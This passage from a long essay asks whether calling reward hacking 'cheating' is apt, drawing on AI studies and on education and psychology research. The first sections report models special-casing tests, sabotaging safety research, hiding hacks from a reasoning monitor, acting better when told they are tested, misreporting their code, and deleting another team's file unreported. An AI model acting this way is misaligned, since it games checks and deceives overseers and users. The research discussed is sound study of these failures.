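The objection applies to METR's remark that o3 "seems perfectly aware that it's cheating". When o3 answered "no", it was classifying a plan in front of it. A useful control would be to show the same plan to a model that had not written it. If that model also answered "no" every time, this would show that models can recognise a hack, but it would be little evidence of what o3 represented while writing one. METR otherwise avoided the ape researchers' mistakes by counting cases, publishing transcripts and reporting the tasks on which o3 approved of its own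 hacks.

Summerfield and colleagues regard specification gaming as well documented and cite it as one reason scheming is possible. They also accept that a reasonable description of a model may include words for intentions. To call something "deception", they want evidence that the agent misled someone while keeping an accurate representation of the truth. The equivalent for "cheating" would be evidence that a model represents the rule separately from the act that breaks it. The best way to get this evidence is to keep the act the same and change only whether it breaks the rule.

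### Changing the label and keeping the act

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, examined what happens when a model learns to reward hack during training. As Rogero summarises it, the model became far more likely to misbehave in other ways. It deceived people, disrupted monitoring and sabotaged safety research. Further training on human feedback stopped this misbehaviour in casual chats but not in more complex tasks. Inoculation prompting, in which the researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, worked better. The model could then learn to hack without starting to misbehave in other ways.

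A sentence permitting the hack affected whether the model later sabotaged research, even though the hack and the reward were the same with or without it. If training only strengthened particular edits to particular files, that sentence should have made no difference. The result is hard to explain unless what the model learned depended on how it classified the hack.

One plausible account is that language models learn from text in which people who cheat also tend to lie and cover their tracks. If the model represents a hack as forbidden, an update that makes the hack more likely may strengthen a general tendency to do forbidden things, because the same parameters serve many kinds of behaviour. If the prompt permits the hack, the update strengthens obedience to an odd instruction. Rogero describes the second half of this account but adds that researchers poorly understand why the method works.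 According to the title of a 2026 paper by Dubiński and colleagues, which Rogero cites, common remedies can hide such misconduct behind "contextual triggers". Some of it may therefore survive the method in situations that nobody has tested.

A concept of cheating in this sense may be only a learned association between kinds of text, and it need not involve any feeling about the act. But it affects what training produces, so a developer who refused to consider it on the principle that machines have no concepts would have missed the remedy.

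In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026), a researcher at Harvard Business School, varied the label after training. The 17 experiments involved more than 20,000 agents, all using released models with fixed parameters. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions told it not to tamper with the tests or write special cases for their inputs, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task.

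Working alone, 7% of agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna broke the rule. In teams, each agent could open a shared record of its teammates' submissions. Among agents that saw a rule-breaking submission marked "accepted" in the record, 94% broke the rule too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The acceptance label accounted for part of the copying. In one experiment, Vaid added to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, and copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another, agents saw no teammate's work, and telling them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted raised the number of cheats from 4 to 30 out of 68. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning.

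Vaid also examined a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, using a probe, a simple detector trained on the model's internal activity to recognise a statement that cheating was permitted. On a scale where 0 is an agent working alone and 1 is an agent with explicit permission, agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted averaged 0.49, while agents that saw the same cheat without a label averaged 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so the probe gives better evidence that seeing a cheat registers as partial permission than that the label adds to it.

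This complicates the claim that an agent "knowingly broke the rule." An employee who sees managers approve a forbidden shortcut may conclude that the rule has lapsed, and an agent that treats "accepted" as permission is doing something similar. Breaking the rule is harder to excuse when the earlier cheat was rejected. In one experiment, a reviewing model rejected all but 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record broke the rule themselves. Vaid's second explanation, that the record supplied a working method where every correct program had failed, fits these cases better, though the agents still broke the rule.

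Models differed widely in Vaid's 2026 experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test in all of them. These differences may not hold in other settings, because another 2026 study, which Vaid cites, found that an earlier Claude model copied hacks far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Vaid also used only programming problems with a single faulty test, and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

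### How often current models hack

In December 2026, news reports such as Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) said that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat. The figures came from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%.

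Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash came last with 62.8%. An older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, scored 14.1%, which suggests real improvement on these scenarios. But the test repeats each scenario only five times, and the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

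The UK AI Security Institute had published its own figures in July. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute ran five models 475 times each on cybersecurity tests. The institute defined cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that was outside the task's scope or explicitly banned by the rules. Like Hamin and Edelman's definition, this one involves no claim about a model's mind. The institute's own researchers had recommended a similar approach a year earlier.

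| Source | What counted as hacking or cheating | Models | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman | Shortcuts in multi-step tasks, such as skipping a check | 13 | 0% to 13.9% |
| Constantin | Shortcuts outside the scope or rules of cybersecurity tests | 5 | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Kouremetis | Illegitimate solutions to cybersecurity tasks | 22 | 33.0% without instructions against cheating, 8.5% under the strictest instructions |
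| Gray Swan | Cheating to complete ordinary tasks | 20 | 0.8% to 62.8% |

The definitions and tasks differ too much for these rows to show a trend. Rogero found mixed evidence on whether more capable models hack more. Rogero also cites a study by the research group Transluce in which nearly 2% of real coding sessions contained severe cases of agents overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work.

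Low scores may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs and added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The cheating rate fell to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). These results are very tentative, according to the post, and two explanations fit them. Fable 5.2 may behave better when told it is being watched, or the line may have made the task clearer, as Hoang's definition did in the chess test, by indicating that the testers cared about the method as well as the score. On either explanation, the model responded to information about what its evaluators wanted.

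### Malice, shame and lasting wishes

The evidence supports two parts of the ordinary meaning of "cheating" for some models on some tasks, though the word usually suggests more. These models represent the rule well enough to state it and to respond when its status changes, and they sometimes break it anyway.

None of these experiments found malice. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it. This harmed the other team, but the agent's task is enough to explain it. The sabotage in Anthropic's study comes closer to malice because it went beyond the hacks that training had rewarded, but a general tendency towards forbidden acts would explain it just as well as a wish to hurt anyone.

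o3 mostly did not hide its hacks the way someone ashamed of cheating might. METR found that it described them accurately in its notes and output. Newer models have been less open about theirs. When the UK institute asked models afterwards whether they had cheated, they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time, according to Constantin, though some may have disagreed about what counted as cheating. peralice found Fable 5.2 falsely claiming that its solutions used slightly different numbers from those in its code.

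Training can lead a model to conceal its hacking even if it feels no shame. Vaid describes an OpenAI experiment in which a monitor read the agents' reasoning and its verdict counted toward their reward. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept hacking, but their reasoning concealed it. Reasoning that mentioned a hack had lost reward, so training made such reasoning rarer.

The evidence is divided on whether models have a lasting wish to cheat. Vaid showed some agents a record containing an accepted cheat and others an empty record, then gave both groups a second problem with an empty record. When the same conversation continued, 70% of the first group cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of the second group. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the extra tendency to cheat therefore depended on the conversation.

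Rogero reports a 2026 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, taught o3 assumptions about what users, developers and the grader preferred, then brought those preferences into conflict. o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training went on. This is evidence that training can produce a stable preference for whatever scores well, at least in one model. It is weaker evidence of a wish that overrides everything else, because although METR's instructions barely affected o3's hacking, a short definition was enough to make Astra play chess without the engine and lose.

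## What classroom research shows about explaining science with wishes and aims

Biology teachers have long had to explain natural selection, which resembles the spread of a hack in that it produces results that look planned. When factory soot darkened the trees of industrial England, birds caught more of the pale peppered moths resting on them and fewer of the dark ones. The dark moths left more offspring, and over generations the population darkened. This happened without any moth wanting to be dark or anyone choosing the colour. Special-casing can spread through a coding agent's training in a similar way, because attempts that score well become more common.

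The term "natural selection" is a human metaphor, since selecting is something people do. Taber and Watts (1996), in *The secret life of the chemical bond*, quote Darwin's belief that "everyone knows what is meant" by such expressions. But many of his contemporaries misunderstood the term and thought natural selection was an agent with goals. Teachers still disagree about whether teleological explanations, which appeal to wishes or purposes, help or mislead pupils. They have classroom studies to draw on, unlike people who argue about using the word "cheated" for reward hacking.

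### Why some wrong ideas survive teaching

To understand something new, people have to connect it with what they already know. In *Cognitive science and science education*, the psychologist Susan Carey describes the paradox this creates for science teachers, who want to replace the ideas that pupils use to make sense of the lesson. Psychologists call this replacement conceptual change, and it is harder than learning a fact. Chi (2013) distinguishes putting a whale in the wrong category, by thinking it is a fish, from merely getting its size wrong, by thinking it is as big as a salmon.

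In *Commonsense Conceptions of Emergent Processes* (2005), the psychologist Michelene Chi, who thinks the most stubborn misconceptions in science are category mistakes, distinguishes direct processes from emergent ones. In a direct process, parts with different jobs cause the overall pattern, as when the heart pumps, valves open and close, and blood flows round the body. In an emergent process, many parts do the same kind of thing at once, and the pattern is the net result. When ink spreads through water, for example, the ink and water molecules bounce around in every direction, without aiming for the clear water. More ink molecules leave the crowded region than return to it because more of them started there.

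The two kinds of process can look alike. Pilots flying in a V follow a leader's instructions, whereas each goose in a V just moves to where another bird's updraft makes flying easiest. Students typically say that the front goose tells the others where to fly. Chi gives this example in *Individualistic and collective causal knowledge structures for understanding sequential and emergent processes* (2023), the latest version of her theory. She also includes a student's explanation that ink particles spread because "they want to even out".

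Her evidence includes a comparison of how well pupils learned the two kinds of process from editions of the same textbook. Half of a group of 24 eighth-graders (aged about 13) initially believed that blood travels in a single loop, from the heart to the body and back. After the group read a 101-sentence passage, only one pupil still believed this, and 71% correctly described two loops, one of them through the lungs. In a separate study, 100 tenth-graders had lessons on diffusion, and only about three came to understand it soundly. The studies used different tests, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference is very large.

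Describing the mechanism did not necessarily make it clear. Chi quotes a textbook that correctly says molecules collide all the time, but then says they move from where there are more of them to where there are fewer. A pupil could easily conclude that each molecule moves that way. Mechanistic wording about AI carries a similar risk. "Training favoured special-casing" is accurate, but some readers will picture a training program with a preference.

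Chi's theory, though not about AI, suggests how someone might interpret the statement that an AI "wanted" points. In the worked example at the start, special-casing rose from 1% of attempts to 88%. This is close to an emergent process, because one rule applied to every attempt and no single attempt caused the rise. A reader who looks for whoever was in control will settle on the agent, and "wanted" seems to confirm it. Removing the word might not help much, because the reader still has no other category for the process. Chi's 2023 paper describes students who readily drop a wrong explanation when challenged and then offer another of the same kind. Similarly, a reader told that the agent did not want points might decide that it wanted to please its makers. Chi proposes teaching people how emergent processes work in general, because teaching one concept at a time has mostly failed.

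Stella Vosniadou's theory predicts a different mistake. She holds that children interpret new information through framework theories, sets of basic assumptions that they rarely question. She and William Brewer identified several mental models of the earth among young children. A child who is sure that people need flat ground to stand on, and then hears that the earth is round, may imagine a hollow ball with people living on a flat floor inside it. Similarly, an adult who assumes that behaviour comes from wishes may combine "it wanted points" with the technical word "reward" and imagine points as a treat. Because this picture is coherent, it should lead to the same wrong prediction repeatedly. For instance, the adult would expect an agent to stop hacking when nobody is giving it points, but models tested by METR hacked on tests that gave them no reward.

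Andrea diSessa doubts that beginners have anything as organised as a theory, a view known as knowledge in pieces. Chi quotes him as saying that intuitive physics consists of "a rather large number of fragments". One fragment, learned from pushing heavy things, is that motion needs a constant push, which works for a wardrobe but not for a spacecraft. On this view, a newspaper reader has no settled idea of why AI systems misbehave, and the article's wording brings different fragments to mind. "Cheated" might suggest that someone who cheats once will cheat again, while "bug" might suggest that a problem stays fixed once it is repaired. The same person could therefore attribute the circling boat's behaviour to its scoring and a chatbot's flattery to its character, without noticing any conflict.

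Word choice matters most if diSessa is right, because a different word would bring a different idea to mind. It matters least under Chi's theory, in which people look for a controlling agent whatever the article says.

### Pupils who hear that animals and atoms want things

*Anthropomorphizing Science* (Legare, Lane and Evans, 2013) reports the most direct test of wording in a classroom subject. The researchers gave 88 children aged 5 to 12 narratives that explained how animals changed over time by what the animals wanted, by what they needed to survive, or by natural selection. They then assessed how far the children accepted evolutionary ideas and used them to interpret the change. The narratives about wants were the least likely to lead to a scientifically accurate interpretation, while those about needs did about as well as those about natural selection.

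The result for needs is surprising, given that Chi's examples of misconceptions include a student's statement that tigers have stripes because they need them for camouflage. Legare and colleagues suggest that thinking about needs can be a step toward the correct explanation. This seems plausible, since describing a need at least identifies what helps an animal survive, and so what selection acts on, while describing a want draws attention to the animal's mind. For the coding agent, the comparable change would be to replace "the agent wanted a high score" with "a program needed to pass the tests to score well". Nobody has tested these two sentences, and adults reading about software may respond differently from children hearing about animals.

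Wording is probably not the only source of the problem. Kelemen and colleagues, psychologists who study how children learn about natural selection, report that students often improve only modestly even after lengthy teaching. Citing work by Coley and Tanner, they trace this to habits of thought that appear early in childhood and are useful in everyday life. A child who asks what a thing is for will learn a lot about tools, but may later assume that a species changes in order to meet a need. If children have this habit before they study any biology, textbooks cannot have created it, though they can reinforce it. Emmons and colleagues (2016), in *Changing Minds With the Story of Adaptation*, list ambiguous or misleading textbook language as one of several obstacles, along with religious objections to evolution.

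In chemistry, the most common misleading explanation of this kind is that atoms react because they "want" a full outer shell of electrons. Taber and Watts describe an interview with Jas, a 16- or 17-year-old chemistry student with good grades. Jas said that a sodium atom wants to form compounds, then agreed that it enjoys forming them and decides to do so after due reflection. The interviewer supplied most of these phrases, so her agreement is weak evidence of what she would have said unprompted. Later she thought that a sodium atom left without a partner would probably feel jealous. But when the interviewer asked soon afterwards what feelings it had, she answered, "No, nothing. None."

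Taber and Watts use such cases to distinguish two kinds of anthropomorphism. In the weak kind, the speaker knows that atoms have no wishes and is using a metaphor. In strong anthropomorphism, the speaker treats the wish as the explanation. A student who thinks that sodium reacts with chlorine because it wants to has no reason to ask about electrical forces, and will get stuck on topics such as hydrogen bonding, where full shells explain little. Taber and Watts offer their interviews as illustrations and leave open whether strong anthropomorphism is an obstacle or only a stage that learners pass through.

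Teaching material from the Royal Society of Chemistry supports the first possibility. It reports that students who start from the atom's supposed need for a full shell often see chemical bonding and forces as largely unrelated. The chemistry educator Vicente Talanquer found teleological explanations in most college students' answers to questions designed to detect them, and described such explanations as a way to satisfy a need for explanation with little mental effort.

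The explanation "The agent cheated because it wanted a perfect score" has the same fault as the full-shell rule. It sounds complete, so a reader may not ask what the grader measured.

### When the human words do little harm

Many teachers use this language anyway. The Royal Society of Chemistry's *Students prefer teleological explanations* warns against it, though its writer admits to having used it. One reason teachers use it is that it holds attention. Taber and Watts cite research by Jay Lemke in which about 20–25% of a class paid close attention when the teacher spoke in formal scientific language, and 80–90% when the teacher switched to human terms. One teacher Lemke recorded described an electron coming to town and looking for the cheapest hotel. Lemke considered this acceptable because the students knew it broke the rules of scientific language.

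Anat Zohar, an Israeli education researcher, has made the fullest case for tolerating human-like and purposeful descriptions in biology teaching. She and Pinchas Tamir studied students' explanations in *Anthropomorphism and teleology in reasoning about biological phenomena* (Tamir and Zohar, 1991). She and Shlomit Ginossar later argued in *Lifting the taboo regarding teleology and anthropomorphism in biology education* (Zohar and Ginossar, 1998) that teachers should lift the ban on such language, relying on two studies of their own. In one, high-school students who accepted a human-like or purposeful description did not necessarily reason that way themselves. In the other, students' own use of such descriptions did not increase when they used a biology textbook full of them.

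The first finding suggests that asking people whether they agree with a sentence can be a poor way to measure misunderstanding, since Jas agreed with nearly everything. The second finding supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to. Zohar and Ginossar point out that children constantly meet this language in popular films and books, so one more textbook may have added little. Likewise, one more headline about a cheating AI might have little effect on readers who have already seen dozens, even if those dozens did affect them.

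Sometimes a single question can reveal what a speaker means. In Science-Education-Research's *A sodium atom wants to donate its electron to another atom*, a student called Lovesh says that an unstable atom will "wanna donate" an electron. When the interviewer asks about the phrase, he pauses for about three seconds, then explains that the nucleus attracts the outer electron less strongly, so another atom can easily attract it. He already knew the physical explanation and was using "wanna" as shorthand for it.

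Manneh, Hamza and colleagues (2018), in *The role of anthropomorphisms in students' reasoning about chemical structure and bonding*, recorded nearly 12 hours of problem-solving classes at a Swedish university and analysed eight passages in which students used human terms to build an explanation. Students used only human terms in two passages, combined them with technical terms into a reasonable answer in three, and did so less successfully in the other three. One successful pair had to estimate and justify the electronegativity of the noble gases (how strongly an atom attracts electrons in a bond). Laughing, they called the gases "satisfied" and "happy" and said that they don't want to let go. They then concluded that turning a noble gas into an ion takes a lot of energy, which was a step towards the answer, though they never spelled out the connection. The study shows that a joke about contented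 atoms can lead students to a relevant physical fact, but it can't show whether these students would have done better without human terms, because every passage was chosen for containing them. Manneh and colleagues also summarise an earlier study by Dorion, in which younger pupils made real progress on diffusion while describing particles in strongly human terms.

Training seems to help people tell causal explanations from teleological ones. Friedler, Zohar and Tamir (1993), in *The effect of age and of learning on the ability to distinguish*, gave a computer-based test to 168 high-school and university students. Causal reasoning improved between the tenth and twelfth grades, and studying biology was a major factor in whether students could make the distinction. The researchers recommend teaching it explicitly and repeatedly. Engineers who tell each other that a model cheated are probably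 like the biology students. Most newspaper readers and legislators have had no comparable lessons, and nobody asks them what they mean, as the interviewer asked Lovesh.

Overall, the classroom evidence favours keeping human words as long as the mechanism is also explained. The case against them is strongest when learners are given only the wish, as in Legare's narratives about wants or the rule about full shells. But this evidence is modest, because much of it comes from small interview studies and the one controlled comparison of wordings involved children.

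### Beginners who expect the computer to understand

People also attribute minds to computers when programming them. Pea (1986), in *Language-independent conceptual "bugs" in novice programming*, examined the errors of beginners from primary school to college. He argued that they assumed by default that "there is a hidden mind somewhere in the programming language" which can interpret what they write, and he called this assumption the "superbug". A beginner may leave out a step because its purpose seems obvious, as it would be to a human assistant. Pea inferred this belief from beginners' mistakes, some of which could have had simpler causes, such as forgetting a rule of the language.

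A similar expectation turns up in conversations with chatbots. O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, screened 11,429 conversations about the programming language Python. The assistant could only read and write text, and could not access the web or run code. In 450 of the conversations, users wrote as if it had an ability it lacked, for example by telling it to fetch data from a web address. Some may only have been experimenting. The assistant explicitly refused in a minority of these conversations, and in some others it made up a result, which would have strengthened the user's mistaken belief. These users were mistaken about the assistant's abilities, whereas Pea's beginners overestimated how much of their meaning the machine could grasp. But O'Brien and colleagues also cite research in which non-experts expected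 a chatbot to understand plain descriptions of what they wanted and, when it failed, blamed the model instead of their instructions.

Pea's superbug would hide the cause of reward hacking. Suppose a developer trains a coding agent against a fixed set of tests and assumes that the agent knows what the tests are for. The developer then overlooks the gap between passing the tests and writing a working program, because they expect the agent to fill it in. When the agent special-cases the tests, the developer assumes it was either unable or unwilling to do the job, and doesn't consider that the grader gave high scores to programs that solved nothing. The usual remedies for an incapable or unwilling worker are more training and sterner instructions, but more training against the same grader would make the hack more common.

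Part of the superbug is now true, because many language models can say what a user intended, as o3 did in METR's study. But the reward depends on what the grader measures, so a model can describe the intended goal accurately and still learn behavior that doesn't achieve it. The remaining mistake is to assume that a machine will do what people mean because it understands what they mean. The word "cheated" may help here, since it implies that the agent understood the goal and did something else, but it doesn't explain why training would produce such an agent.

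### How people explain a learning agent

A few studies have asked lay people to explain reinforcement learning, though not reward hacking. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people watched agents learn to cross a grid of tiles and described what they thought was happening. Of the 264 statements collected, 36 were about the agent's knowledge, 23 were about its goals, such as "It is trying to avoid the ice", and only 18 were about how it updated what it had learned. The observers attributed goals to the agent without news coverage telling them what it wanted, as Chi's theory would predict.

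*Grounding Insight* (2026) reanalysed a larger set of 816 such statements and found that observers tend to equate visible success with learning. They often mistook an agent's exploration for aimlessness, although agents may learn most while they seem to be failing. Someone with this habit would misjudge reward hacking, thinking that the boat that circled in the lagoon had learned nothing, though it had learned to score very well, and that a coding agent had learned to program because it passed every test.

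Showing people an agent's rewards can help them understand it. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) compared several ways of explaining an agent that played a game of attacking forts. Participants who saw the rewards often said that the agent was driven to maximise its score. One wrote that it "always tried to get as high a possible total sum" as it could. Only eight people noticed a subtle flaw in the agent's estimates, which the researchers called "paranoia", and all eight had seen the rewards. The numbers are small, but intentional wording did not prevent these participants from understanding the agent. Unlike most news readers, they could see what earned points.

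Children can learn the basic idea of reward too. After a lesson with virtual robots in *ARtonomous* (2022), 14 of 15 middle-school students described an agent that learns from rewards, penalties or experience. But when they explained what they had done in the activity, only three mentioned things like problems in their models or the robot's rewards. *TrainYourSnakeAI* (2025) also reports that middle-school students could understand what a reward function does.

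Some teaching materials present reward as a treat. AI dětem's *Reinforcement Learning*, a school lesson, compares the program to a chicken that gets a reward only for pecking a pink dot, and adds that "it won't even think about other colors". A pupil who learns this will rightly expect the program to do whatever earns points, but may also think that it gets something it enjoys, an idea that *Models Don't "Get Reward"* criticises. The Raspberry Pi Foundation (2025), a British charity that promotes computing education, warns teachers that learners without a sound mental model of AI may take literally the human words used to describe it.

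### How far training resembles evolution

The comparison with natural selection works best for explaining how a tendency arose. Biology teachers object to the false claim that foxes got sharp teeth because their ancestors wanted them. They don't object to saying that a fox raids a henhouse because it wants a hen, which is correct and helps a farmer protect the hens.

The same distinction applies to trained language models. "Special-casing spread because the agent wanted points" repeats the mistake about the teeth, since training can spread a hack whether or not the agent wants anything. "The agent edited the test because it was trying to get a pass" describes what a finished model did on one occasion, and could be true. Nothing in a population of moths represents darkness as a goal, but some language models represent the rule they are breaking, and at least one came to favour whatever its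 grader preferred. Research on how to teach evolution therefore provides little evidence about whether wishes are the right way to explain what a trained model does.

The parallel with natural selection is imperfect even for training, because mutations do not anticipate what will help an animal survive. A language model in training can work out that the tests do not change, write a special case as a result, and have that behaviour reinforced. Selection then explains why the hack became common, but the model's own reasoning may be part of why it first appeared. A strictly mechanistic account modelled on biology lessons would leave out that reasoning.

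The other difference concerns responsibility. Biology teachers try to persuade pupils that nobody designed the moth. A reader who applied that lesson to AI would be wrong, because people chose the tests, the grader and when to stop training. Animal breeding is a better comparison here. Breeders who selected bulldogs for flat faces also produced dogs that struggle to breathe. The breeders did not intend this, and the dogs did not want it, but the breeders chose what to select for.

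## What experiments on metaphor and grammar show

Most people learn about a case of reward hacking from a headline and a few paragraphs. Psychologists have tested how wording affects readers of texts this short, mostly on subjects other than AI. They give two groups the same facts with a few words changed, then compare the groups' judgements.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

In the best-known of these experiments, the psychologists Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011, *Metaphors We Think With*) gave 485 students a paragraph of crime statistics about an invented city called Addison. The paragraph described crime either as a wild beast preying on the city or as a virus infecting it. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the students who read about a beast proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest proposed social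 reforms, such as better schools.

In a second experiment the two versions differed by a single word, and the gap was almost as large (71% and 54%). Readers seemed unaware of the metaphor's influence. Only 3% of the students in the first experiment named the metaphor as the part of the report that influenced them most, and most of the others named the statistics.

The position of the metaphor also seemed to matter. When it came in the first sentence, 40% of "beast" readers and 22% of "virus" readers chose to look further into policing or prisons. The difference disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor affects how people interpret what they read next. If so, the word "cheated" affects readers' interpretation more in a headline than in a closing paragraph.

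None of these experiments included a plain version of the report for comparison, so they could not properly show whether "beast" pushed readers towards enforcement or "virus" pushed them away from it. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) added a version that called crime "a problem". In its four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, people ranked five policies. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) had found that the effect persisted when people chose from a list like this.

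Steen and colleagues found no effect of the metaphor in any of their four experiments. The largest had 1,026 participants and scored each person from 0 to 2 by how many of their top two choices were enforcement rather than reform. The average score was 1.10 when the text called crime a "problem", 1.05 when it called crime a "beast" and 1.09 when it called crime a "virus".

Reading about crime seemed to change opinions, whatever the wording. In the two experiments that measured opinions before and after, the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States. The questions may explain part of this rise, because the first was about the country's top ten cities and the second about one city where crime had just surged. Still, a report of an AI system misbehaving might move readers towards stricter regulation whichever verb the journalist chose.

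Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, differently. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people rated it at 59 in 2011 but at 37 in 2014. Steen and colleagues had counted the policy as enforcement, as the original studies did. Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform, and pooled data from the largest of the four experiments with data from 526 new participants. They found that 34.0% of "beast" readers and 29.6% of "virus" readers chose enforcement. When the policy was counted as enforcement, "virus" appeared to make people in the same data more favourable to enforcement.

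An effect that reverses when researchers reclassify one answer is weak evidence, even if they had a good reason to reclassify it. A further experiment avoided this problem by offering only two policies, street patrols and education reform. Among people who read the "beast" version, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read the "virus" version. That gap is less than half the original one. It is also much smaller than the gap between Republicans (71%) and Democrats (49%) in the same experiment, whereas in 2011 the metaphor had seemed to matter more than party.

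The reply also questioned whether "problem" is a neutral word, since replacing "beast" with it makes the sentence less vivid as well as removing the metaphor. Any test of "cheated" faces the same difficulty, because replacing the word with a mechanistic description also makes the sentence duller.

### The average effect of a metaphor

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 experiments with 34,783 participants in total. It included only experiments comparing a political message that used a metaphor with one that did not, so it left out the 2011 crime study. It reports results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary).

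The average effect was 0.11. If answers follow a bell curve, about 54% of people who read the metaphor would score above the average of those who did not, compared with 50% if the metaphor had no effect. On the same scale, the gap is about 0.5 in the first crime experiment and about 0.2 in the two-policy experiment of 2015. Those experiments compared two opposing metaphors, which should produce a larger gap than comparing one metaphor with plain text.

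Metaphorical words had an average effect of only 0.04, compared with 0.22 for what Brugman and colleagues call metaphorical concepts. An article uses such a concept when it covers an election as a race by reporting who is ahead, with or without racing vocabulary. This kind of coverage also changes what readers learn, so the larger figure is weaker evidence about the effect of wording. The equivalent for reward hacking would be an article about a machine outwitting its makers rather than one about how a company chose its tests.

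The effect also depended on what the experimenters measured. Metaphorical words shifted beliefs, including blame and perceived threat, by 0.27, but shifted attitudes, such as support for a policy, by only 0.03. The figure for beliefs comes from 16 experiments and is imprecise, with a margin of error from 0.06 to 0.48. If this pattern holds for AI, the word "cheated" might affect whom readers blame for a reward hack but have little effect on which laws they support.

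The true averages could be lower, because experiments published in journals found larger effects (0.13) than those in dissertations and other outlets (0.05), though this difference could be due to chance. The measured averages could also understate the effects of metaphor in real politics. According to *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a systematic review, analysts of political language typically study more negative and extreme metaphors than experimenters test. "Went rogue" is more extreme than "found a loophole", and may have a stronger effect. But people also have reasons to overestimate such effects. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) observe that, with so much money and power at stake, people are drawn to "fantastical stories about the manipulative powers of language".

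### Who toppled the candle

Grammar can affect blame without any metaphor. In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) asked 236 students to judge Mrs Smith, whose napkin caught fire on a candle and started a restaurant blaze. Some students read an agentive version, which made her the subject ("she toppled the candle"), while others read a non-agentive version ("the candle toppled"). Those who read the agentive version blamed her more (4.83 against 4.01 on a seven-point scale) and thought she should pay more of the $1,500 damage (an average of $935 against $689).

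In a second experiment, readers also learned how much an independent panel had blamed her. The agentive version still added $153 to the average payment, but the panel's verdict had a much larger effect, with readers asking for $426 when the panel had blamed her a little and $974 when it had blamed her a lot. This suggests that an article about reward hacking would influence blame more by reporting who chose the tests than by changing its verbs.

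The third experiment used an event that most participants already knew about, the 2004 Super Bowl show in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. Readers assigned Timberlake 39% of the blame when they read that he "tore part of the bodice", and 30% when they read that "part of the bodice tore". The gap was similar among people who also watched the video. Readers of the first version attributed less of the event to chance, but they blamed Jackson no less and wanted the broadcaster, CBS, to pay about the same fine. By analogy, a reader who blames an AI agent more may not blame its developer any less. But neither version of the text gave CBS a role in the accident, whereas a writer describing a hack has to decide whether to mention the developer.

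*Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) repeated the first two experiments and found the same effects among English speakers in the United States, but mixed results among Croatian students. Posavec's (2023) master's thesis on grammar and blame, *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja*, reports the sizes of these effects and a new test in which 462 Croatian speakers read 13 other accident stories. The grammar affected blame in four of the stories and punishment in none. The effect therefore looks reliable for the candle story in English, but it may not extend to other accidents. These results don't show how much of the difference is due to the language and how much to the stories.

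The table shows how these effects compare with those of metaphor. The last column assumes that answers follow a bell curve.

| Comparison | Source | Effect (d) | Share above the other group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphorical words, effect on attitudes | Brugman and colleagues | 0.03 | 51% |
| Metaphorical words, effect on beliefs | Brugman and colleagues | 0.27 | 61% |
| Candle story, blame, original study | Fausey and Boroditsky | 0.53 | 70% |
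| Candle story, blame, US replication | Tonković and colleagues | 0.58 | 72% |
| Candle story, blame, Croatian replication | Tonković and colleagues | 0.18 | 57% |

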